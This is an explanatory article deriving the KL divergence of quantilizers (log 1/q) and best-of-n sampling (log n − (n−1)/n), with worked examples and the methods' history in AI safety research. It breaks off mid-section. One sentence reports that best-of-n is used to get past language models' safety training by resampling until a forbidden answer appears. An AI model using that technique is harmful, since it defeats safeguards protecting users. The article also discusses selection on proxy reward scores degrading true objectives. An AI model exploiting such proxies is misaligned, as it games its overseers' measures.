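# KL divergence of quantilizers and best-of-n sampling as functions of q and n

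## What are quantilizers and best-of-n sampling, and what does KL divergence say about them?

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling are two rules for choosing high-scoring outcomes while staying fairly close to ordinary behaviour. Both use a numerical score to rank outcomes and start from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions or answers, such as the replies a language model would give to a question. A q-quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution by score. Best-of-n sampling draws n outcomes independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Lowering q or raising n favours high scores more strongly. At q = 1 or n = 1, the result is an ordinary draw from the base distribution, while a tiny q or a huge n almost always gives an outcome very near the top.

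Researchers usually measure the size of that push with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It compares the new distribution with the base and is zero only when the two are identical.

### The two procedures on one example

Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers to a question, each with probability 1/1,000, and no two answers have the same score. We rank them from 1 (worst) to 1,000 (best).

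A 5% quantilizer (q = 0.05) keeps places 951 to 1,000 and picks one of those 50 answers with equal probability. Each now has a probability of 2%, which is 20 times what it had before. If the base distribution were uneven, an answer twice as likely as another in the top 5% would still be twice as likely after the cut. If the cut falls within the probability of a single answer, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that probability to bring the total to 5% before rescaling.

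Best-of-20 draws 20 answers, possibly with repeats, and returns the one with the highest score. The answer ranked k-th from the bottom is returned when all 20 draws rank k or lower but not all of them rank below k. The probability of this is (k/1,000)^20 − ((k−1)/1,000)^20. For the best answer, this gives 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.98%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formula for any finite set of answers with distinct scores.

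| Place (1,000th is best) | Base | 5% quantilizer | Best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 0.1% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 975th | 0.1% | 2% | 1.22% |
| 951st | 0.1% | 2% | 0.76% |
| 950th | 0.1% | 0 | 0.75% |
| 855th | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10% |
| 500th | 0.1% | 0 | 0.000004% |

The quantilizer's probability of returning an answer drops to zero between the 951st and 950th answers, while best-of-20's declines gradually. All 20 draws miss the top 50 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, and best-of-20 then returns an answer that the quantilizer never would.

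People nonetheless treat the two as versions of one method because they are run in similar ways. To run a 5% quantilizer on a language model, an engineer can use a large sample to estimate the score that only 5% of answers reach, then draw answers until one reaches it. That takes 20 draws on average. Best-of-20 also takes 20 draws but needs no threshold. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers out of language models, uses this shortcut. It describes sampling the model several times and returning the top output, and calls the result a quantilizer.

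### Where the two methods come from

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2015 paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 AI conference. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI systems. She was worried about maximisers, agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility (the score, in this setting). The designers of a maximiser have to write down a utility function, and they will probably leave something out. The paper's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A weak agent with this utility function would probably do little damage, but a powerful one could find the actions where the omission matters most, because an action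 that ignores an omitted cost can score higher than one that respects it.

Taylor's remedy was to limit how far the agent can stray from a distribution that people have some reason to trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The score still influences the choice, but only among actions that the base distribution makes reasonably likely. If the goal is to lower cancer rates, killing the patients with some other disease might score well, but hardly anyone would do it, so the base distribution gives it very little probability and a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely pick it. Taylor also showed that, for any non-negative cost function, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. As MIRI concedes, this protection depends on the quality of the base distribution. If human-like actions are often disastrous, their expected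 cost is already high, and the bound is higher still.

Quantilization also belongs to an older line of thought about satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing agents is that they might build a maximiser to do the job, since its results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if handing the job to a maximiser is improbable under its base distribution.

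Developers use best-of-n to get better output from a language model, typically scoring the candidate answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call it the default recipe for improving a model's answers at the time of use, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged and developers can draw all the samples in parallel. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, its system for answering questions with the help of a web browser, the best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning (adjusting a model's weights to raise its score), perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n winners, and that other researchers use the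 method to get past models' safety training by sampling until a forbidden answer appears.

Taylor's worry also applies to best-of-n, because the reward model's score is a proxy score for the true objective, such as whether an answer is helpful. If selection on the proxy score is strong enough, the true objective may stop improving or fall. This is a reason to keep n modest, much like the reason to keep q away from zero.

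### KL divergence and the density ratio

Both rules change the probabilities of outcomes. The density ratio, which is an outcome's new probability divided by its base probability, describes this change. For the 5% quantilizer, the ratio is 20 for each of the top 50 answers and 0 for the rest. For best-of-20, it falls from 19.8 for the top answer to almost 0 for the worst. The best-of-20 ratio cannot exceed 20, because an answer must be drawn to win, and its chance of being drawn at least once in 20 tries is at most 20 times its base probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the general bound, a density ratio of at most n, to limit how much an inaccurate reward model can distort the selection.

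The largest density ratio matters for safety because it limits how much more likely any event can become. If one answer in 10,000 from the base is harmful, a maximum ratio of 20 means that at most 20 in 10,000 will be harmful after selection, even if the score favours those answers.

KL divergence condenses all the ratios into one average:

KL(new ‖ base) = sum over outcomes of new probability × log(new probability / base probability).

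The average uses the new probabilities as weights, so an outcome counts in proportion to how often the new rule returns it. Take a case small enough to work by hand, which Beirami and colleagues use as their first example: a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, of which one scores 0 and the other 1. Best-of-2 returns the worse output only when both draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/4. The better output therefore has probability 3/4. The density ratios are (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5 and (3/4)/(1/2) = 1.5, and

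KL = 3/4 × log 1.5 + 1/4 × log 0.5 = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

The result is 0.131 nats, since the logarithms are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this equals 0.189 bits. The scores 0 and 1 only determine which output wins, so scores of 0 and 1,000 would give the same KL.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Weighting by the base probabilities and inverting the ratios gives 0.144 for the same example. For a quantilizer with q below 1, the reversed divergence is infinite, because the base distribution can produce outcomes that have zero probability under the quantilizer. For best-of-n, it is finite but large. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives it as n − 1 − log n, which is about 16 nats at n = 20, compared with about 2 in the usual direction. The convention in this field is to measure the new distribution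 relative to the base, and every KL value from here on follows it.

OpenAI says that KL "measures how much optimization we have done", and supports this reading with a simple case. If someone draws from the base distribution until a draw passes some test, the KL of the result is the negative logarithm of the chance of passing. A test that one draw in 20 passes gives a KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats. Adding a second, independent test with the same pass rate leaves one draw in 400 and raises the KL to 6.0 nats. KL therefore adds across independent tests, which is roughly how one would want a measure of selection pressure to behave.

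KL divergence also gives different methods a common scale. Reinforcement learning has no n or q, but the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model can still be measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore describes the true score as a function of KL for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically train with reinforcement learning to a KL of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL. Developers also treat a small KL as a sign that a model has kept its earlier abilities.

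### The rank scale

We can describe both rules more simply using an outcome's rank, which is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 950th answer has rank 0.95 and the best has rank 1.

If the score has a continuous distribution, so that no single score value has positive probability, then the rank of a random draw from the base is uniform between 0 and 1. This follows almost directly from the definition of rank. For example, the outcomes with rank 0.3 or less are the worst-scoring 30%, so a draw from the base lands among them 30% of the time. The rank therefore has a density of 1 between 0 and 1 for every such base distribution, whether the outcomes are essays or stock trades.

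The q-quantilizer turns this flat line into a block. The density is 0 for ranks below 1 − q and 1/q for ranks above that, so the block's area is q × 1/q = 1, as a probability distribution requires.

For best-of-n, the winner's rank is the largest of n independent uniform numbers. That maximum is at most u exactly when all n numbers are, which has probability u^n, as Beirami and colleagues note. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1), which *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) also states. At n = 20, the density is 20 at the very top, 7.5 at rank 0.95 and 1 at rank 0.854. Outcomes ranked below 0.854 are rarer than in the base distribution. Larger n concentrates the winners nearer the top. At n = 64, 47% of winners (1 − 0.99^64) come from the top 1% of the base distribution.

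The base has height 1 everywhere on this scale, so the height of each curve is also its density ratio. KL depends only on these ratios, whose only parameter is q for the quantilizer and n for best-of-n. For a continuous score, doubling all the scores or taking their logarithms therefore leaves the KL unchanged, because the ranks stay the same. The KL is log(1/q) for the quantilizer and log n − (n−1)/n for best-of-n, though for a language model, whose individual sentences each have positive probability, the second expression is only an upper bound.

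In the running example, the KL divergence is 3.00 nats for the 5% quantilizer and 2.05 nats for best-of-20, even though the largest density ratio is essentially 20 in both cases. Changing q or n to make the KL divergences equal would make the largest ratios differ. It is not obvious whether a cautious designer should hold fixed the KL divergence, which is an average, or the maximum ratio.

Some of the people who use KL most doubt that it is a good way to compare different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n, both in improving the true score and in degrading it, and took this as a sign that KL is inadequate for comparing optimisation across methods. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) points out that distributions with the same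 KL can behave very differently. In its experiments, the length of the answers varied widely without the estimated KL reflecting it. Those warnings mostly concern methods that retrain a model. Quantilizers and best-of-n are much more alike, since both only reweight the base distribution by rank and have a single parameter. Are a quantilizer and a best-of-n sampler with the same KL equally cautious?

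## How far is a q-quantilizer from its base distribution?

The KL divergence of a q-quantilizer from its base distribution is log(1/q). Every outcome the quantilizer can return has a density ratio of 1/q, because the rule keeps a fraction q of the base probability and scales it up until it totals 1. KL is the average log of this ratio over the quantilizer's own draws, and the ratio is the same for all of them, so

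KL(quantilizer ‖ base) = average of log(1/q) = log(1/q).

Outcomes below the cut do not affect the average, since the quantilizer never returns them.

| q | Largest density ratio | KL in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 9.97 |

KL grows slowly as q shrinks. Halving q adds 0.69 nats, or one bit, and dividing it by ten adds 2.30 nats. A KL of 10 nats requires a q of e^−10, which keeps about one outcome in 22,000.

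A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution equals the log of the largest density ratio, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Under other rules, the density ratio can vary among the outcomes returned, and the KL divergence is then lower than the log of the largest ratio.

The reversed divergence is infinite for any q below 1. Some researchers avoid such infinities by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* (2026) uses a minimum of one in a million. The result depends mostly on the minimum chosen. For the 5% quantilizer on 1,000 equally likely answers, a minimum of one in a million would give a reversed KL of 6.4 nats, and a minimum of one in a billion would give 13.0.

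### The smallest change that guarantees a top outcome

The derivation uses the scores only to pick out a set of outcomes with total probability q, so restricting the base distribution to any other set with the same probability gives the same KL. For example, if one draw in 20 passes a test, restricting the base distribution to outcomes that pass gives the same KL as a quantilizer with q = 1/20. This operation is called conditioning in probability theory. It gives the distribution someone should assign to a draw from the base after learning only that the draw fell in the set.

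Conditioning is also the smallest change, measured by KL, that makes an event certain. To see why, take an event A with base probability q, and let α be any distribution that puts all its probability on A. Conditioning on A gives each outcome in A its base probability divided by q. The ratio of α to the base is therefore 1/q times the ratio of α to the conditioned distribution. Taking logs and averaging over α gives

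KL(α ‖ base) = log(1/q) + KL(α ‖ base conditioned on A).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if α is the conditioned distribution. Every distribution confined to A therefore has a KL of at least log(1/q), and only the conditioned distribution reaches that minimum. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) proves the same bound with the log-sum inequality. The paper uses the result to justify keeping the relative probabilities of a scanned text's possible readings unchanged when only some of those readings are stored.

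In the running example, a rule that always returns the best of the 1,000 answers also guarantees an answer from the top 5%, but it has a higher KL than conditioning on the top 5%. Its KL is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Restricting the choice to the top 50 answers contributes 3.00 nats, and always picking the same one of those 50 contributes the other 3.91 (log 50).

A designer who wants every action to come from the top fraction q, and otherwise wants to stay as close as possible to the base, should therefore use a quantilizer. This does not mean that a quantilizer achieves the highest average score for its KL. Insisting that every draw come from the top fraction is expensive, and a designer may do better by relaxing that demand. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), a paper on how to revise beliefs, considers the case where an event must have some probability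 λ that may be less than 1, and identifies the revision with the smallest KL. This revision scales all outcomes inside the event by one factor and all outcomes outside it by another. If 90% of draws must come from the top 5%, the factors are 0.9/0.05 = 18 and 0.1/0.95 = 0.105, and

KL = 0.9 × log 18 + 0.1 × log 0.105 = 2.60 − 0.23 = 2.38 nats (before rounding the terms).

Letting one draw in ten come from below the cut thus saves 0.62 nats compared with the 5% quantilizer.

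The link between conditioning and minimal KL extends beyond quantilizers. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) describes Bayes' rule as a special case of minimising KL under constraints, wherever conditioning is unambiguous. Conditioning can be ambiguous when the event has probability zero, as it does for a maximiser with a single best outcome under a continuous base distribution. As q approaches zero, log(1/q) grows without limit, so this maximiser's KL divergence from the base is infinite.

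### What the number of bits means

The KL divergence of a q-quantilizer from its base distribution is log2(1/q) bits, which is the number of times you would have to halve the base distribution to reach a fraction q. Some people have concluded from this that a quantilizer is little more than an optimiser with a short output. They claim that an optimiser that always finds the best strategy that fits into b bits performs about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−b, whatever the goal, give or take a fixed number of bits.

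The quantilizer can match the optimiser if short strategies are likely under the base distribution, for example if the base generates strategies by running random bits as programs. A strategy that fits into b bits then has a base probability of at least 2^−b, up to a constant factor that depends on the encoding. If q is no larger than this probability, every strategy in the top fraction q scores at least as well as that one.

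The optimiser can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of pseudo-random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 2^b is in the top 2^−b, so the first such draw is probably within the first few multiples of 2^b entries. Specifying its position takes b bits plus a few more, and describing how to generate the list takes a fixed number of additional bits. The optimiser can therefore specify this strategy, and will use it unless it can specify a better one.

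If this argument is right, quantilizing might seem to add nothing to the older idea of limiting an AI system's output, which many safety researchers consider inadequate. The argument is reasonable as a rough account of performance, but it only guarantees that the optimiser reaches the lowest score in the quantilizer's range. With a few extra bits, the optimiser would beat most of the quantilizer's draws, but not necessarily their average, which a few enormous scores could dominate.

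This argument is much weaker when applied to safety, because a fixed number of bits can greatly change Taylor's cost bound. Ten extra bits divide q by 1,024. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this would raise the limit on expected cost from 10 times that of the base distribution to more than 10,000 times.

The comparison also depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. If the score reflects success, a 25% quantilizer based on their attempts always makes coffee, with a KL of only two bits. If the base were random motor signals instead, nearly every draw would leave the robot twitching on the floor, and q would have to be tiny for the quantilizer to make any coffee. An optimiser can do much more with two bits by choosing among four human attempts than by writing a strategy from scratch, where two bits achieve almost nothing.

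Choosing the best of four human attempts is best-of-4 sampling. For a continuous score, its KL is log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats, less than half the 25% quantilizer's 1.39. It still fails to make coffee one time in 16, when all four attempts fail. Two methods that each use two bits of choice can therefore differ in KL by more than a factor of two. The number of bits measures how strongly a quantilizer selects relative to its base, so a designer also has to look at the base to judge how capable or dangerous the result is.

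### When the cut falls inside an outcome

The formula log(1/q) is exact when some set of top outcomes has a total base probability of exactly q. Such a set always exists for a continuous score. It also exists for a discrete base if the cut falls between two outcomes, as it does for the 1,000 answers at q = 0.05. Otherwise, the cut falls inside a point mass, a single outcome with positive probability, and the quantilizer has to split it.

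Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the split precisely. List the actions in order of score, and find the lowest score M for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. The action with score M is the boundary action. Then:

- each action above the boundary gets its base probability divided by q;
- the boundary action gets whatever probability is left over;
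- every action below the boundary gets zero.

Carey also proves that no action, including the boundary action, gets more than 1/q times its base probability. The boundary action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so multiplying each of their probabilities by 1/q would give a total of at least 1. The probability left over for the boundary action is therefore at most 1/q times its base probability.

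The KL then falls short of log(1/q). Let S be the total base probability of the outcomes above the boundary, and p the base probability of the boundary outcome. The quantilizer returns an outcome above the boundary with probability S/q, and the density ratio there is 1/q. It returns the boundary outcome with probability 1 − S/q, which equals (q − S)/q, so the density ratio there is (q − S)/(qp). Averaging the logs of the two ratios gives

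KL = log(1/q) − (1 − S/q) × log(p/(q − S)).

A fair coin shows how large the correction can be. Let heads score 1 and tails 0, and set q = 0.6. Heads is above the boundary, so S = 0.5, and its probability rises to 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. Tails is the boundary outcome and gets the remaining 1/6. The correction is 1/6 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.268 nats. Subtracting it from log(1/0.6) = 0.511 leaves a KL of 0.243 nats, less than half of what the simple formula gives.

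| q | log(1/q) | Actual KL for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.693 |

Below q = 0.5, the KL stops rising because the quantilizer already returns heads every time. The same thing happens with any discrete base once q is below p_top, the probability of the best outcome. Nothing lies above the boundary, so S = 0, and the formula reduces to log(1/p_top). If a language model already gives its best answer 30% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a KL of log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats instead of log(1/q) = 6.91. Its largest density ratio is 3.3 instead of 1/q = 1,000. For best-of-n on the fair coin, Beirami and colleagues also find that the KL never exceeds log 2 for any n.

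The correction is tiny when every outcome is rare. It equals (p/q) × x × log(1/x), where x = (q − S)/p is the fraction of the boundary outcome's base probability that falls within the top q. Since x × log(1/x) is at most 1/e, the correction is at most 0.37 × p/q. For long answers that each have a probability below one in a million, the correction at q = 0.01 is less than 0.00004 nats. It matters for short replies such as "yes", which can be much more probable.

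Ties in score can also affect the KL divergence, even when individual answers are rare. Suppose half of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Carey follows Taylor in allowing any order among tied actions. A 10% quantilizer may then keep only an arbitrary fifth of the correct answers by probability, for a KL of about log 10, or 2.30 nats. A different convention divides the available probability among all tied answers in proportion to their base probabilities. This keeps every correct answer, and the KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Both versions always answer correctly, so the arbitrary order adds 1.61 nats without raising the score.

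### Drawing until the score passes a threshold

Engineers can avoid splitting outcomes by using the threshold shortcut from the running example. If a single draw passes the threshold with probability w, the KL is exactly log(1/w), even for a discrete base, because the rule conditions on a set of whole outcomes. But w cannot take every value. With the fair coin, it can be 1 or 0.5 but not 0.6.

The KL also determines the cost of sampling. On average the rule needs 1/w draws, which is e^KL, so a KL of 6.91 nats takes 1,000 draws. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) studies this problem for models whose output must satisfy a strict constraint. Drawing until an answer satisfies the constraint reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, but it is slow when few answers do. The paper's remedy is to train a second model that satisfies the constraint more often, and then to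 filter that model's answers instead. The filtered answers may no longer have the same relative probabilities as those of the original model. By the identity used above to prove that conditioning is minimal,

KL(ideal ‖ second model) = log(1/acceptance rate) + KL(ideal ‖ filtered second model),

where the ideal is the original model's filtered distribution. The first term on the right measures wasted draws, and the second measures distortion.

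A threshold rule matches a q-quantilizer only if w, the share of draws that pass, equals q. Usually w is unknown, though an engineer can estimate log(1/w) by counting draws. If someone aims for the top 5% but sets the threshold slightly too high, so that only 4% of draws pass, the KL is log 25 = 3.22 nats instead of 3.00. The mismatch can be much larger when the same threshold applies to many questions. Half of the model's answers might pass on an easy question, for a KL of 0.69 nats, and perhaps one in 1,000 on a hard question, for a KL of 6.91. A quantilizer adjusts its cutoff for each question, so its KL never exceeds log(1/q) on any question.

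A model trained to imitate the top fraction q of a base distribution is not guaranteed to have a KL divergence of log(1/q) from it. Carey built quantilizers by training neural networks on the highest-scoring human demonstrations of a task. People recorded 3,835 demonstrations for a simulated hopping robot, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 had only about 38 to learn from. Carey points out that such a network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution and may perform worse than the theory guarantees. Its KL from the human demonstrators may also differ from log 100.

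## Where does the formula log n − (n−1)/n come from?

A quantilizer gives every outcome it can return the same density ratio, so its KL divergence is the log of that ratio. Under best-of-n sampling, the ratio rises with the outcome's rank, from almost 0 at the bottom to n at the top. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over the selected outcomes, which equals log n − (n−1)/n if the score has a continuous distribution.

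### The derivation

On the rank scale, the winner is the largest of n independent uniform numbers. Its rank is at most u with probability u^n, so the density ratio at rank u is n·u^(n−1). The log of this ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u, and KL is its average over the winners. Since log n is constant, we only need to find the average of log u.

Integration by parts gives the average:

average of log u = ∫₀¹ log u · n·u^(n−1) du = [u^n · log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

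The bracket is zero at both ends, because log 1 is 0 and u^n shrinks faster than log u grows as u approaches 0. Therefore

KL = log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

The −1/n can also be explained without calculus. If u is uniform, −log u exceeds t with probability e^(−t). A light bulb's lifetime in years has the same distribution if the bulb lasts a year on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The winner has the largest u and so the smallest −log u, which corresponds to the first of n bulbs to fail. Failures come n times as often with n bulbs as with one, so the first comes after 1/n of a year on average, and the winner's log u therefore averages −1/n.

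Mroueh also uses waiting times, but matches the best score to the longest wait. The proof reduces the KL between the best of n scores and a single score to the KL between the longest of n waits and a single wait. This works because relabelling outcomes while preserving their order doesn't change the density ratios.

The calculation compares two distributions of ranks, but a developer cares about the distributions of answers. For a continuous score, the two divergences are equal. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that an answer's density ratio is n times the (n − 1)th power of its rank. Answers with the same rank therefore have the same ratio, so averaging over answers gives the same number as averaging over ranks.

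Statisticians studied this kind of quantity before language-model researchers needed it. They call the k-th smallest value in a sample an order statistic, and best-of-n selects the largest one. In *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) examined the KL divergence between order statistics and the distribution that produced the data, mainly by converting values to ranks. *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* (2020) describes it as a known result that some divergences involving order statistics are the same for every continuous distribution. The best-of-n formula gives one of these divergences.

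The algebra also works for fractional n. At n = 1.5, it gives a KL of 0.07 nats. Beirami and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from best-of-n when n is fractional, though researchers use fractional values when they train models to imitate best-of-n.

### Why the correction is almost one nat

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1/n of the base distribution has a KL of log n. Best-of-n is similar, and OpenAI's post on its mathematics describes log n as a naive but roughly correct guess for its KL. The formula subtracts (n−1)/n because the best of n samples can fall below the top 1/n.

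Take n = 100. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives every outcome above rank 0.99 a density ratio of 100. Best-of-100 has that ratio only at the very top:

| Rank | Density ratio, best-of-100 | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.995 | 60.9 | 4.11 |
| 0.99 | 37.0 | 3.61 |
| 0.98 | 13.5 | 2.61 |
| 0.97 | 4.9 | 1.59 |

Each 0.01 drop in rank lowers the log ratio by about one nat. The winner's average rank is 100/101, or 0.990, which is almost exactly at the quantilizer's cutoff, so the average log ratio is about one nat below log 100. The exact difference is 0.99 nats, which gives a KL of 3.615 nats.

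The same thing happens at any large n. The log ratio falls by about one nat for each 1/n of rank, and the average winner is about 1/n from the top, so the average log ratio is about one nat below its maximum, log n. The subtracted term, (n−1)/n, approaches one nat as n grows but never reaches it. It matters most when n is small. At n = 2, it is half a nat out of log 2 = 0.69, so log n alone is more than three times the actual KL divergence. At n = 60,000, log n is only 10% too large.

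### The values, and what another nat costs

The last column of this table gives the probability that all n draws miss the top 1/n, which is (1 − 1/n)^n. As n grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%.

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL in nats | Winners from below the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.636 | 31.6% |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.835 | 35.6% |
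| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.175 | 36.5% |
| 100 | 4.605 | 0.990 | 3.615 | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.909 | 36.8% |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.002 | 36.8% |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats to the KL divergence, which is close to 0.69 for all but the smallest n. Each further nat takes about e (2.72) times as many samples. The divergence is 3.17 nats at 64 samples, 4.17 at about 175, and 5.17 at about 480.

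Best-of-n soon needs too many samples to be practical. Reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, and reaching 20 nats takes e^21, or about 1.3 billion. If a model needed one second of computing for each answer, 10 nats would take about 17 hours per question and 20 nats about 42 years. OpenAI concludes that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimisation.

Raising n from 64 to 100 by mistake adds only 0.44 nats of KL divergence, which can reassure a developer. But the largest density ratio rises in proportion to n, from 64 to 100.

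### How the formula became a standard axis

Language-model researchers were using the formula by 2020. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) states it in a footnote, without a derivation or any condition on the base distribution. Stiennon and colleagues were training models to summarise Reddit posts, starting from a baseline model trained on example summaries. Besides reinforcement learning, they tried best-of-n with several reward models, and they listed a KL for each best-of-n version, from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 at n = 512.

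They wanted to measure how far each method had moved from the baseline. One of their reinforcement-learning models had a KL of 19.0 nats, and best-of-n would need about 485 million (e^20) samples per summary to match it. They also used best-of-n to compare ways of scoring summaries, with n as high as 2,048 (a KL of 6.6 nats). Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, gave much worse results than selecting by their reward models. Best-of-n suits this comparison because, as they point out, it depends only on the order of the scores.

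Plotting score against KL also requires the winners' average score for each n. Running best-of-64 many times and averaging the results is wasteful, because each run uses 64 answers to produce one number. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a more efficient method. The method draws N answers, with N at least as large as n, sorts them by the reward model's score, and averages the winners' scores over every possible group of n answers from that batch. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. From worst to best, the answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their scores have weights 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in the average. The same batch gives an estimate for every n up to N.

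They scored the selected answers with a second reward model trained on separate data, because the first might overrate the answers it had selected. The estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected the estimates to be too high at larger n, because selection would start to favor answers that the second model also overrated.

For a fixed amount of compute per answer, it generally worked best to draw several samples but not too many. For their main tests, the developers chose best-of-4 for their smallest model, best-of-16 for the middle one and best-of-64 for the largest. By the formula, the KL divergences they found worthwhile were 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time.

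Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao brought the two calculations together in OpenAI's 2022 post, which plots WebGPT's performance as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which they wrote with John Schulman that year, uses both in its best-of-n experiments. The paper computes average scores with the WebGPT method and KL with the formula, which it credits to Stiennon and colleagues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used runs of up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, to choose an equation for the true score as a function of KL. They then tested its prediction on a run with 60,000 samples, which extended the KL range by only about 4 nats.

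By the time Beirami and colleagues examined the formula, researchers usually compared methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL. Beirami and colleagues list six works that use the formula, including *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023). Scheurer and colleagues had to estimate the KL of their retrained models by drawing 2,000 texts and computing how probable each was under the models they were comparing. For best-of-64, they used the formula's value of 3.17 nats.

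Because the formula uses only n, the horizontal position of a best-of-n result does not depend on the particular model or reward model. The reward models in the scaling-law experiments ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and at n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats for all of them. If an answer were probable enough to make the formula inaccurate, the plot would not show the error.

The formula also measures distance only from the distribution that the samples were drawn from. Stiennon and colleagues drew their summaries at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model favour its more likely words, so their KL values are distances from the baseline at that temperature. The distance from the same model at the ordinary temperature of 1 would generally be different, because lowering the temperature changes the distribution before any selection.

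### Which assumptions does the formula need?

Hilton and Gao's post states the formula for base distributions with no point masses. Beirami and colleagues say that the formula's derivation also implicitly assumes that every answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one. They require n²δ to be much smaller than 1, where δ is the highest probability of any single answer.

Both descriptions are fair, but the absence of point masses only makes δ zero. For the formula to be exact, ties in score must also have probability zero. A pass/fail score produces ties. If half of a continuous base distribution passes, the winner is a random passing answer whenever any draw passes, so the KL never exceeds log 2, however large n is. Beirami and colleagues rule out ties by assuming that every answer has a different score.

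The post also gives question–answer pairs as an example of something to sample, and applies the mathematics to WebGPT. Each possible written answer is a point mass, however improbable it is, so a language model does not meet the post's condition. Using the formula for a language model therefore requires the approximation that Beirami and colleagues describe.

The accuracy of that approximation depends on n as well as on the model. If all scores differ and no answer has a probability above one in a million, n²δ is at most 0.004 at n = 64, and the formula should be very accurate. At n = 60,000, n²δ could be as high as 3,600 under the same limit, so the condition no longer gives any assurance that the formula is accurate.

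## Why is the best-of-n formula only an upper bound for language models?

The formula log n − (n−1)/n treats the winning draw as a point on a continuous scale of ranks. But a language model returns whole answers, and an answer with a base probability of 2% covers 2% of that scale. Several papers had stated the formula as an exact equation for language models. Beirami and colleagues disproved this in a January 2024 preprint, later published at ICML 2025. They showed that the true KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n if the set of possible answers is finite and no two answers have the same score.

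### The exact probability of each answer

For a given answer, let F be the probability that a draw from the base distribution scores no higher than that answer, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F − F⁻ is the answer's own base probability. Best-of-n returns the answer with probability

F^n − (F⁻)^n.

This generalises the calculation for 1,000 equally likely answers, where F was k/1,000 and F⁻ was (k−1)/1,000.

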